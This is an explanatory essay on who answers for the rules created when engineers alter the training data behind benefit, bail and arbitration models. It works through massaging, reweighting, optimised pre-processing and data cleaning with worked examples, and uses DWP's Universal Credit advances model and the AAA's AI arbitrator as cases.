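# Accountability when engineers change the data behind legal decisions

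## Automated decisions, their training data and who answers for them

Public bodies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a visa, an inspection or bail. An algorithm, rather than a person, derives each model's rules from training data, a file of past cases with their facts and outcomes. Engineers often alter this file first by deleting records, filling gaps, making some cases count for more than others, or changing the recorded outcomes. Lauren Boswell and Arjun Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of Fake Data in Legal AI*, argued that people who do this to legal data are in effect making rules. If they are right, somebody ought to answer for those rules, but it is often hard to say who.

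### How a model learns from past cases

Imagine a benefits office that pays emergency grants and holds records of 10,000 earlier applications. Four of them might look like this:

| Application | Monthly income | Monthly rent | Children | Postcode area | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900 | £650 | 2 | North | granted |
| 2 | £900 | £650 | 2 | South | refused |
| 3 | £1,900 | £600 | 0 | North | refused |
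| 4 | £700 | £500 | 1 | South | granted |

Income, rent, children and postcode are the features, the facts that the model may use. The last column holds the label, the outcome recorded for a past case. During training, an algorithm searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the features. In a simple model, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm compares the scores with the 10,000 labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this until further adjustments no longer reduce them.

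The office then picks a threshold. If it picks 0.6, a new applicant who scores 0.64 gets the grant and one who scores 0.58 does not. Nobody chose the weights, which were calculated from the file, so a change to the file can change the result for someone who applies years later.

It matters what the labels record. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes software that applies rules officials have already written, models that imitate past human decisions, and models that predict a later event, such as whether a borrower repays. The imaginary office's model is of the second kind, because its labels are officers' grants and refusals, including the bad ones. A bail model is usually of the third kind and predicts an event such as a failure to appear in court. The second and third kinds can overlap, because someone often has to judge whether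 the event happened. For example, police forces that want to predict crime tend to use arrests as labels instead, and officers choose whom to arrest.

A model decides a claim when the office pays or refuses on the score alone, and advises when an officer sees the score and makes their own decision. Real systems can fall between the two, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one that resembles the imaginary office. People who claim Universal Credit, a UK state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a public record of the system, the model was trained on the outcomes of past advances and gives each new request a probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. That employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests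 from a control group to guard against reviewer bias.

DWP therefore says that the model makes no automated decisions. That seems fair for refusals, but the same record mentions requests "approved automatically", so the model helps decide who waits for a human check and who gets the money straight away. The wait is short, with a median of one day for people whom the model flags and an employee then approves.

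### Why engineers change the data

Some changes are routine cleaning, but even these can affect the model. A file of 10,000 applications will contain duplicates, mistyped incomes and blanks where the rent should be. The engineer can delete an application with a blank or fill in a guess, such as the average rent. If most of the blanks belong to people in informal lodgings, deleting those applications leaves little data about them for training the model.

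Other changes are meant to correct for past discrimination. Applications 1 and 2 in the table match in everything except postcode, yet the office granted one and refused the other. Suppose the pattern runs through the whole file because officers used to distrust people from the southern estates. A model trained on that file will learn to weigh postcode as the officers did, and will keep doing so after they have retired. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that automation can make such judgments look objective, so that people examine them less closely than they would have examined the officers.

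Removing the sensitive column does not fix this. If most residents of the southern estates belong to one ethnic minority, a model trained without ethnicity data can still infer much of it from the postcode. A feature that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy, and Boswell and Prakash use the American zip code as their example. They also describe a feedback loop in which police patrol an area more heavily, record more crime there, and so produce data that leads the model to send them back.

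Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as the office would if it marked down applicants for their ethnicity. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, as the postcode weight does. Boswell and Prakash regard disparate impact as more insidious, and it is the main reason researchers developed methods for repairing data.

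A common way to measure a disparity is to divide one group's rate by another's. If the office grants 50 percent of applications from one ethnic group and 35 percent from another, the ratio is 0.7. In *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025), DWP treats any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. A notable ratio does not prove discrimination, since groups may differ in ways that properly bear on the decision. DWP therefore looked at how often the model flagged a group and how often an employee then refused the flagged requests.

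In the year to March 2025, the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees refused the flagged requests of both at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, the model flagged more people and fewer of those flags were correct. DWP saw only "minimal concerns" of discrimination but committed to retraining the model. DWP could test for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

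One way engineers can respond to a finding like this is to change the training data. A data change means deleting, filling in, reweighting or relabelling data, or adding artificial cases, before the model learns from it. When the purpose is to make the model fairer, this is usually called pre-processing.

### The claim of Boswell and Prakash

Boswell, from the University of Sydney's law school, and Prakash, from its school of computer science, criticized pre-processing. They wrote that machine learning practitioners "quasi-make the rules by repairing data" and should therefore face scrutiny. With the word "quasi", they stopped short of saying that an engineer who relabels a case enacts a law.

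Boswell and Prakash start from the common law, in which courts follow their own earlier decisions, or precedents, and a decision stands unless a court changes it on appeal. They reason that an engineer who changes a past outcome from "refused" to "granted" has reversed that decision within the training data without any appeal. They expect the damage to be slow, because it would be nearly impossible to know whether a given result depended on original or repaired data, and precedent could shift in steps too small for anyone to notice. They also object that practitioners carry out these repairs in a language the public does not understand. They would rather leave the data alone and correct the model or its outputs.

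They called their own legal critique very rudimentary, and they illustrated it with fictitious cases rather than a real example of someone altering a court's training data. They mentioned visa processing in Australia and risk scores in American criminal justice, but their argument is about courts and case law. Most of the systems now in use are administrative. In a benefits office, one officer's decision does not normally bind the next officer. The rules come from statutes, regulations and internal guidance, and past decisions apply those rules, well or badly. Whether the claim holds for courts therefore doesn't settle whether it holds for administrative offices.

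### Where models decide or advise today

The broadest count is in the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which studied 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. It found AI most prevalent in public services, justice and civic participation, and less common in tax administration and policy evaluation. Because the count includes many kinds of use, it gives little indication of how many models are used to judge individuals.

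The UK publishes more detail than that. By April 2026, its government website listed 125 records of algorithmic tools, all but nine released since the start of 2025 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The advances model, which DWP introduced in 2021, was still in use. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Over three years, employees refused around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million.

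The best-known example in criminal courts is COMPAS, a risk score from the American company Northpointe that judges have consulted on detention before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that this gave the company influence that had belonged to the state. More generally, they argue that outside specialists who build such systems make substantive policy choices without the authorisation that the original institution had. Their argument concerns who may hold power, which is not quite the same as who must answer for using it, but both questions tend to arise about the same people.

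Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute take it to a private decision-maker, has come closest to what Boswell and Prakash imagined. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues it. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an association official as saying that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment".

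The model learns from past rulings to draft new ones, but outsiders cannot readily check which rulings it learned from. Awards are often confidential, and Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, notes that the training data may be incomplete, selective or curated by the institution. She also expects some arbitrators to defer to the draft in front of them. As of March 2026 the system had not issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association nevertheless expects to extend the system eventually to consumer and employment disputes.

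A Quebec ruling of April 2026 shows that a human signature does not always settle who made a decision. An arbitrator had relied on legal sources that an AI tool had made up. The Superior Court overturned his award and held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). The case involved invented sources rather than altered training data, but the court examined how the arbitrator had reached the decision he signed.

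### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely to mean good conduct, but this definition is narrow enough to test against a real case. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and they only need to be possible.

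This definition excludes two practices that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because for Bovens accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

In the benefits office example, suppose that before training, an engineer relabels 200 southern refusals as grants and 200 northern grants as refusals, so that both areas have equal grant rates. A northern applicant then scores 0.58 instead of the 0.61 she would have scored with the original data. The office refuses her and she appeals. For the refusal, every element of Bovens's accountability relationship is present, because the office must give reasons, and a tribunal can question them and overturn the result.

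The applicant does not know that the data was relabelled, so she cannot complain about it, and the tribunal has no reason to ask. If the tribunal did ask, it would struggle to identify who was responsible, because one person wrote the code, a manager wanted equal rates, and a contractor may have supplied the method. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The office's duty to give reasons may cover her income and rent but not the model's training data. If she wins, the tribunal corrects her refusal but leaves the 400 changed labels in place, where they can affect the next applicant.

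An accountability gap exists when a choice affects people but no identifiable person (the actor) must explain it to a body (the forum) that can judge it and impose consequences. The remedy depends on whether the actor or the forum is missing. A missing actor is probably easier to supply. Bovens points out that a forum can hold the whole organisation or its head to account without tracing each person's part. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, likewise observe that the accountable person may be someone who did not cause the harm, such as an official who bought the system.

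DWP's advances model meets part of the definition. The public record names a senior official as responsible for it, and the department's top civil servant has written to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about its results. But the record's entry on data cleaning reads only "Withheld", under an exemption in freedom of information law. A claimant can appeal against a refused advance in the ordinary way, but DWP offers no separate process for challenging the model.

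## How changing the data changes a decision

With the simplest methods, anyone can work out by hand how altering the records changes a new applicant's outcome from a grant to a refusal. Researchers have published many such methods, and programmers no longer have to write their own. AIF360, a free software toolkit for reducing bias in models, includes functions for reweighting and optimised pre-processing. To reweight the data, the programmer specifies which groups are privileged and which are not, and the function returns a file in which some cases count more than others.

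### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train accurate models whose favourable decisions would not depend on sex or ethnicity. They first confirmed that removing the sensitive column is not enough. When they trained a model on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. One of their remedies was massaging, which flips the labels of selected past cases.

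Suppose a small benefits office holds 100 past applications, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Officers granted 30 of the applications from A and 20 of those from B, so the grant rates are 60 and 40 percent. An engineer massages this file in five steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the original file and use it to score every past application for how likely a grant was.
2. List B's refused applications, with the highest score first.
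3. List A's granted applications, with the lowest score first.
4. Change the first M refusals on B's list to grants, and the first M grants on A's list to refusals.
5. Train the final model on the altered file.

The number of flips in each group is

M = (gap in grant rates × size of group A × size of group B) / total number of cases

which here gives 0.2 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 5. Each pair of flips lowers A's rate by two points and raises B's by two, so five pairs close the 20-point gap. Both groups end with 25 grants. The total stays at 50, which suits an office with a fixed budget.

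Kamiran and Calders flip the outcomes of borderline cases because the preliminary model is least sure of them, so changing them should reduce accuracy the least. They also suggest, when describing a related method, that discrimination is more likely to have changed the outcome of a case near the border. That seems plausible, since an officer who distrusted group B would probably still have granted an overwhelming claim and refused a hopeless one. But it remains an assumption, because nobody reopens the old files. A low score shows that a grant in group A was unusual for its facts, but there can be good reasons for such a grant.

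The formula also removes the whole gap, including any part with a lawful explanation. If applicants from B had higher incomes on average, officers applying the rules correctly would have refused more of them. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged this problem and left it for later work. They gave the example of a car insurer, which may properly refuse drivers with several accidents even if more of those drivers are men.

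They also discussed a rival method that looks for individuals who were treated differently from similar people in the other group, and keeps relabelling until the outcomes are consistent. They wrote that the resulting data was "probably more desirable" than their own from a legal point of view, but they were unsure whether it would train a fairer model.

### Reweighting

Kamiran and Calders called massaging "rather intrusive" and offered reweighting, the method Amsterdam later chose for its welfare checks, as an alternative that leaves every label alone. Each past case receives a weight:

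weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of such cases the file would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it does contain. In the example, half the applications come from A and half of all applications were granted, so the expected share of grants to A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual share is 0.30, so each of these grants gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83.

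| Past cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, granted | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| A, refused | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B, granted | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B, refused | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |

During training, an error on a case with weight 1.25 counts 1.5 times as much as an error on a case with weight 0.83. Massaging reverses A's five weakest grants and leaves the other 25 unchanged, while reweighting gives all 30 slightly less weight. For algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some cases and delete others in proportion to the weights. In one version, preferential sampling, they start with the borderline cases.

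These methods reduced the gap in Kamiran and Calders's tests. On the census data, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels, which they conceded is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. In a benefits office with prejudiced officers, some of the drop in accuracy would occur because the model had stopped copying the officers' prejudiced decisions.

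### One applicant and her five neighbours

Suppose a new applicant from group A arrives, and the office uses a nearest-neighbour model, one of the types that Kamiran and Calders tested. The model finds the five past applications most like hers in income, rent and number of children, and makes the decision that most of them received. All five come from group A. Officers granted three and refused two, so she gets her grant.

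If massaging has flipped two of those three grants, the same five neighbours now count as one grant and four refusals, and the office refuses her claim even though her circumstances, the rules and the budget haven't changed. With reweighting, three grants at 0.83 and two refusals at 1.25 each add up to 2.5, so her claim depends on how the software breaks ties.

| Training data | Support for granting | Support for refusing | Result |
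|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | granted |
| Massaged, two grants flipped | 1 | 4 | refused |
| Reweighted | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |

Massaging changes only five of A's 50 labels, but the changes are not spread evenly, so two can fall among one applicant's five neighbours without unusually bad luck. It changes the grants with the lowest scores, and a past grant scores low when officers refused many similar applications. These grants therefore tend to be close to both grants and refusals. When a new applicant's neighbours are similarly mixed, one or two labels decide the vote. An applicant surrounded by clear grants would probably get the same decision with or without massaging. Massaging thus has most effect on hard cases, where an officer would have had to use judgment.

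Boswell and Prakash made a similar point with a fictitious applicant called Plato, whose comparison cases all switch from favourable to unfavourable. Their example is more extreme than it needs to be, because when the vote among comparison cases is close, changing one case can reverse the decision. A single change would also be much harder to spot in a file of thousands.

Using more neighbours can soften the effect. With nineteen neighbours instead of five, two flips can overturn a majority of 11 to 8 but not one of 12 to 7. When Kamiran and Calders raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, the model became more accurate, but more of the original gap remained.

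The other is overlap between the groups. The final model does not use group membership, so if people in A and B live in similar circumstances, our applicant's neighbours will include some people from B whose refusals were changed to grants. The two sets of flips then partly cancel out. They cancel least when the groups differ in postcode, rent or another proxy for group membership.

Massaging also helps some applicants. A woman from group B with two grants and three refusals among her neighbours may now get the money, and if the officers were prejudiced, she is the kind of person they used to turn away. Whether the refusal in group A is an injustice or the end of an undeserved advantage depends on whether officers were right to make those two old grants, and the method provides no way to find out.

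### Optimised pre-processing

Massaging changes only outcomes. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, let the facts change too, and treated the choice of changes as an optimisation problem. Write X for the facts of a case, Y for its label and D for the protected characteristic, with X̂ and Ŷ for the altered facts and label. A computer then looks for the alteration that does the following:

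- **Objective:** minimise Δ(p(X̂,Ŷ), p(X,Y)), the overall difference between the altered data and the original.
- **Fairness limit:** keep J(p(Ŷ|D), p(target)) ≤ ε, so that each group's rate of favourable outcomes stays close to a target rate.
- **Distortion limit:** keep E[δ((x,y), (X̂,Ŷ))] ≤ c, so that the expected change to any one kind of person's record stays small.

Calmon and colleagues measure the distance J by dividing a group's rate by the target, subtracting 1 and ignoring the sign. In the office with 100 applications, the natural target is the overall grant rate of 50 percent. Group A's rate of 60 percent and group B's rate of 40 percent are both at a distance of 0.2. If the largest allowed distance, ε, were 0.1, the engineer would have to bring A down to 55 percent or less and B up to 45 percent or more. Massaging corresponds to an ε of zero.

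To set the distortion limit, someone first assigns penalties δ to different changes, such as one point for moving a person into the next age band. The limit c caps the average penalty separately for each combination of group, facts and label. If c is zero, no penalised change is possible. Calmon and colleagues point out that, without a distortion limit, replacing everyone's record with a random one from the same file could perfectly satisfy the other two conditions.

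The result is a set of probabilities for changing each kind of record, so one of two identical past cases may change while the other does not. Once the model is in use, a new person's facts go through the same random alteration before the model scores them, so someone aged 24 could be scored as if they were over 25.

Calmon and colleagues demonstrated the method on about 5,000 American criminal records, with reoffending as the label. They set a penalty of 2 for changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" and 10,000 for the reverse. With ε at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the recorded reoffending rate of African-American men fell from 59.3 to 40.4 percent, and that of white men from 43.0 to 40.4 percent. The rates for women stayed the same.

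Even with that huge penalty, the reoffending rate in the data rose for middle-aged white men with one to three earlier offences, apparently because altered records of other people had moved into their category. The labels record whether someone reoffended, not an officer's judgment, so the method marked some people who had reoffended as people who had not, rather than correcting a biased decision.

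Calmon and colleagues wrote that the fairness limit "should be informed by societal considerations". It could come from a legal standard such as the four-fifths rule or, failing that, from consultation with experts and stakeholders. They said much less about who should set the distortion penalties. Those in the demonstration were "reasonable to our judgement", and a practitioner could tune them.

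Boswell and Prakash objected that an engineer could set c arbitrarily, without legal oversight or guidance. The objection seems right about c but less so about ε. With c at 0.25, the computer found no solution for an ε below about 0.2, so stricter fairness (a lower ε) required allowing more distortion (a higher c). Unlike massaging, whose assumptions can go unstated, the method at least forces someone to write these choices down as numbers.

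### Repaired distributions and artificial cases

Distribution repair changes the recorded facts about people but not their labels. In the version that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, the engineer adjusts each feature until both groups have roughly the same distribution of values, while everyone keeps their rank within their own group. If the typical defendant has four earlier arrests in one group and two in the other, both might have three after the repair.

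James Johndrow and Kristian Lum proposed a related method that, as Boswell and Prakash describe it, removes all information about race from each feature, producing a race-adjusted number of arrests. There is a good argument for this if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, but the adjusted number appears nowhere in the defendant's record.

Engineers can also add cases that never happened. The best-known technique, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), takes a real case of a rare kind, finds a similar one and creates a new case somewhere between them. From two granted applications, one with an income of £700 and rent of £500 and the other with £900 and £600, it might create a third grant with £800 and £550. No officer ever decided these new cases, but each lies between two real ones and is given their outcome, so Boswell and Prakash overstate the point when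 they call such cases completely random in both facts and outcomes.

Public bodies have tried some of these techniques in routine work. Ferreira and Rocha (2025), in *From Pre-labeling to Production*, studied the engineering behind Brasil Participativo, a Brazilian government platform where citizens had submitted more than 42,000 policy proposals. The team used a language model to assign the first labels, then experimented with resampling and synthetic data, which helped only a little with rare topics. The study also found a lack of versioned datasets, which makes it hard to tell later which data produced which model. The stakes were low because the model only sorted proposals by subject.

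### Deleting, filling in and merging

Routine cleaning has no fairness target, but it changes decisions in the same way. Suppose an old application has a blank where the rent should be. The applicant paid £300 in cash for a room, and the officer refused the claim because the rent was low. If the engineer fills the blank with the office average of £550, the file now shows a refusal at a rent of £550, and the model becomes slightly more likely to refuse people who really pay that much. Merging categories has a similar effect. If the engineer sorts incomes into bands of £1,000, the model receives the same value for a monthly income of £1,010 as for one of £1,990.

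Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, measured how much the method of filling in missing data can matter. They took American data for predicting income, deleted values at random from the training data, and filled the blanks using seven methods. Five were standard, such as using the average or copying from similar people. They designed the other two to make models disagree as much or as little as possible. For each filled-in file, they trained 100 models, kept those that performed well enough, and counted the people on whom at least two of these disagreed.

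Between 14 and 24 percent of people had a result that changed with the office's choice among several equally good models, depending on the method used to fill in missing data. The filling method can therefore determine, for up to a tenth of the population, whether the choice of model affects their result. This does not mean that switching methods reversed the decision for 10 percent of people. Accuracy stayed about the same across methods, so a manager who checked only accuracy would miss the difference.

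It is hard to predict who benefits from a given way of cleaning data. Bhatti (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, compared ways of handling missing values on three standard datasets. Deleting incomplete records gave the fairest results on average, although one might expect it to harm the groups with the most missing values. The effect often depended on which algorithm Bhatti trained afterwards. Bhatti created the missing values artificially, so the result may not hold for a particular office's data. The study also measured fairness between groups, which does not show whether any particular applicant was treated fairly.

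Another approach is to try every reasonable combination of choices and see how much the results vary. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) calls these methods "multiverse analysis." The largest example here is *One Model Many Scores* (2023), which predicted which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. It varied nine choices, including whether to drop small racial groups from the training data and how to group ages and incomes, and trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

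The models' fairness scores, which measured the largest difference in error rates between racial groups, ranged from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). Most of the models performed about equally well by a common measure of predictive quality, so an engineer could have chosen a fairer or a less fair one with little visible loss in quality.

This range needs some caution because some of the choices concerned the algorithm or the threshold instead of the data, and the worst models were useless as predictors. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) warns against pushing such analyses to extremes. It cites a critic who said that one analysis, with 3.6 billion combinations, overstated the uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. The fairness scores also describe groups, so they do not show how many individuals would have received a different answer.

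### How many individual decisions change

*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct count of people whose predictions change when engineers apply methods for reducing bias. The researchers trained an ordinary model on each of five datasets, then applied several of these methods. One of them, learning fair representations, alters the data by replacing each record with a new set of numbers that hides the protected characteristic but keeps as much other information as possible. They ran this method ten times on each dataset.

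| Dataset | Predictions changed, average of ten runs | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Bank | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| COMPAS (US reoffending) | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Credit | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Dutch census | 25.8% | 4.6% |

On the reoffending data, the method changed the prediction for about a quarter of people in a typical run, but only about 3 percent had their prediction changed in every run. For most of the people affected, the change therefore depended partly on chance. Who was affected also depended heavily on the choice of method. When Krco and colleagues compared methods that reached similar accuracy and fairness, fewer than 9 percent of the people affected by any of them were affected by all of them. Most of those methods don't change the data, so this instability is not limited to methods that do.

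*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) explains that the same training code can produce different models on different runs, because it relies on random numbers and because the software may carry out the calculations in different ways. A person's result could therefore change after retraining even if nobody had changed the data. To blame a refusal on a data change, an investigator would need to know how often that person is refused across several models trained on the original data.

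Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, tested whether people keep their rank within their own group. They compared rankings before and after several fairness methods, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Feldman's distribution repair scored between 0.77 and 0.99 for everyone together, so it mostly preserved the order. On the American income data, though, it scored 0.77, which means more than a tenth of all pairs of people swapped places.

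Learning fair representations did much worse. Among women in the same data it scored 0.002, so their new order was almost unrelated to the old one. It also cut the share of people with a favourable prediction from 24.7 to 0.5 percent. An office with a budget to spend would correct that by lowering its threshold, but it would then be selecting people in a nearly random order.

Goethals and colleagues accept some reordering, but they prove that it makes sense only if the original data was unfair within each group as well as between groups. If officers disliked southerners but judged them correctly relative to one another, there is no reason to move one southerner ahead of another. Several of the methods they tested reorder people even though no one has claimed that such unfairness exists.

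These counts show that a data change can alter a large share of individual results. They come from research benchmarks, so they don't measure how many results changed in any real benefits or visa system, and none of them covers massaging or reweighting.

### Language models trained on legal material

Developers adapt a general language model to legal work by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Choosing these examples is also a data decision, and evidence from 2026 shows that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's legal answers, at least in small models.

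Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, fine-tuned three sizes of one model on 2,165 questions and answers about Bangladeshi statutes. On one English-language test, the smallest model's score rose from 2 to 34 out of 100. The largest, with four billion parameters, showed no detectable net gain, because it improved in Bangla but got worse on several English tests. Whether the training helped or harmed a user therefore depended on the language of their question.

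A model can score better without having learned to apply the law. A later paper with the same main title, *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), tested six models before and after fine-tuning and gave them the relevant section of the statute. Fine-tuning changed how the models answered but did not detectably increase their reliance on the section they were given. Some of what models learn from such training is the expected format of an answer.

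Both papers compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Neither compares the answers of two copies of the same model trained on different selections of past rulings, which would be the closest parallel to massaging. That experiment would be particularly useful for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

The choice of training data may affect a model's decisions. *Judge AI* (2026), which tested a GPT model as a judge in an international war crimes case, explains why the researchers decided against fine-tuning it. Sympathy had swayed human judges in the same experiment, but their written reasons never mentioned it. A model trained on published opinions would therefore be unlikely to learn about that influence. The paper also lists the "contestable decisions" that fine-tuning requires, starting with the scope of the training data.

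*WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes how the developers of LuWen, a Chinese legal language model, chose its data. They used 100,000 examples, of which 30 percent were legal. About 6,000 came from legal examinations, and only about 500 paired a case with its final judgment. The developers reduced the share of legal consultations so that these would not dominate, and when a statute changed, they replaced the affected content. Updating old answers makes sense for most users, but if a dispute arose before the amendment, the old answer may still be correct.

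## When a change to data amounts to a legal rule

A data change can alter many decisions without being a legal rule, as when a power cut corrupts part of a benefits office's file. Statutes offer a starting point for telling the two apart. Arkansas, where courts dealt with an algorithm for allocating home care, defines a rule as a statement by a public agency that sets out, explains or carries out law or policy and has "general applicability and future effect", according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act*. The statute uses "order" for the final outcome of a particular matter. Talbert (2026) writes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that American courts also look at whether an agency's action binds officials in practice.

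These sources suggest four tests. A data change works like a legal rule if:

- it is general, covering a class of people and not one named person;
- it governs future cases;
- officials follow it in practice;
- it settles something the law left open.

The power cut fails the last test, because nobody chose anything.

### Five changes to one file

If the office uses its model every day, nearly any change to the training data will pass three of the tests: it affects everyone with similar facts, it affects only people who apply later, and it takes effect whenever staff act on the score. Whether the change amounts to a legal rule therefore usually depends on whether the law had left a question open and the engineer answered it.

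| Data change | Question it may settle | Works like a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate records | None, if a software error entered one application twice | No |
| Filling in missing income with the average | What to assume about people who did not state their income | Sometimes |
| Dropping a region with poor records | Whether that region's conditions should count | Usually |
| Reweighting by nationality | How large a gap between nationalities is acceptable | Yes |
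| Flipping past outcomes | Which past decisions the office should stop copying | Yes |

Even removing duplicates can set policy. Suppose the office refused a woman in March and paid her in April on the same figures. If the engineer treats the two applications as duplicates, he or she must delete one of the outcomes. Keeping the refusal trains the model to treat people in her position as ineligible. If the engineer makes the same choice for every repeat applicant in the file, it amounts to a policy on second applications.

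When an applicant's income is missing, the regulations may already specify what officers should assume, and an engineer who fills in anything else breaks the law. If the regulations don't cover this, the effect of filling in the average depends on where it is used. Using it only in the training data shifts the model's weights a little. If the software also fills blanks in new applications, the office treats everyone who leaves the box empty as earning, say, £1,400 a month, which is hard to distinguish from a written rule to the same effect.

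An engineer who removes a region from the data may have no policy in mind. If an island district lost half its files and the engineer discards the rest, the model will apply mainland practice to islanders, regardless of what they pay for rent or heating. Intention is not one of the four tests, and its absence makes no difference to an islander who is refused. But a court would probably find it harder to recognise a rule that nobody knew they were making.

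Reweighting by nationality and flipping outcomes are the clearest cases, because both need a target for how equal two groups' grant rates must be, and discrimination law seldom gives an exact figure. An engineer who sets the gap to zero has chosen that figure. Flipping outcomes also replaces officers' decisions in the data.

The line is hardest to draw when the effect is small. Talbert would exclude minor software changes that do not "materially affect outcome distributions". That seems sensible, but massaging can change many people's results without changing the number of grants. An office would therefore have to count the people whose results changed and allow for changes due to chance.

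### The argument, premise by premise

Boswell and Prakash never set out their argument as numbered steps, but it can take this form:

1. The office's decisions depend on past records.
2. Changing the records changes outcomes for a class of people.
3. The law did not dictate the change.
4. Officials follow the model's output.
5. So the engineer has made a rule without authority.

**Dependence on past records.** This holds only where the office uses a trained model. Many public algorithms are formulas written by hand. *Italy*, a survey of that country's law on automated decisions, describes machine learning systems as less common (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026). A formula written by hand has no training data to alter, although its author may well have made a rule.

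The benchmark results only partly support the premise that changing the data changes outcomes for a class of people, because repeated runs often changed different people's predictions. A rule should apply to people because of something about them. If a second run would have affected different people, the engineer has changed the odds for the class without setting how its members are to be treated. The premise is better supported for massaging, which targets borderline cases in a named group.

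**A change the law did not dictate.** Equality law may require an office to address a biased file. Galetta and D'Ancona report that in 2019 the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court, derived such a duty from European data protection law. Under this duty, public bodies must correct factors that make data inaccurate and prevent discriminatory effects. An engineer who removes prejudice from old labels could fairly claim to be carrying out the law.

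That defence justifies the goal but only partly justifies the method. An office could meet the duty by reweighting or massaging the data, changing its threshold or giving up the model, and each option would help and harm different people. Unless the law specifies one, someone at the office has to choose. The defence is strongest when the office corrects a specific error, such as a file that still records a refusal after a tribunal has overturned it, because the tribunal has already decided what the label should be.

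Offices often say that their officials make the decisions themselves. Italian courts give this argument legal weight. Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025) quotes a 2025 ruling in which the Consiglio di Stato distinguished algorithmic decisions from tools that merely support human decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the case of Eric Loomis, who received a six-year prison term after the trial court saw his COMPAS score. According to Monterossi's *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency*, the Supreme Court found no due process violation because the score was only one consideration among many and the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without it.

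A person can correct a score only if they know what it leaves out. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) argues that an official can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing the reasons for the number, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence must understand its basis to decide sensibly whether to do so. An officer who sees only a score of 0.58 faces the same kind of decision as the judge but lacks the information to make it sensibly.

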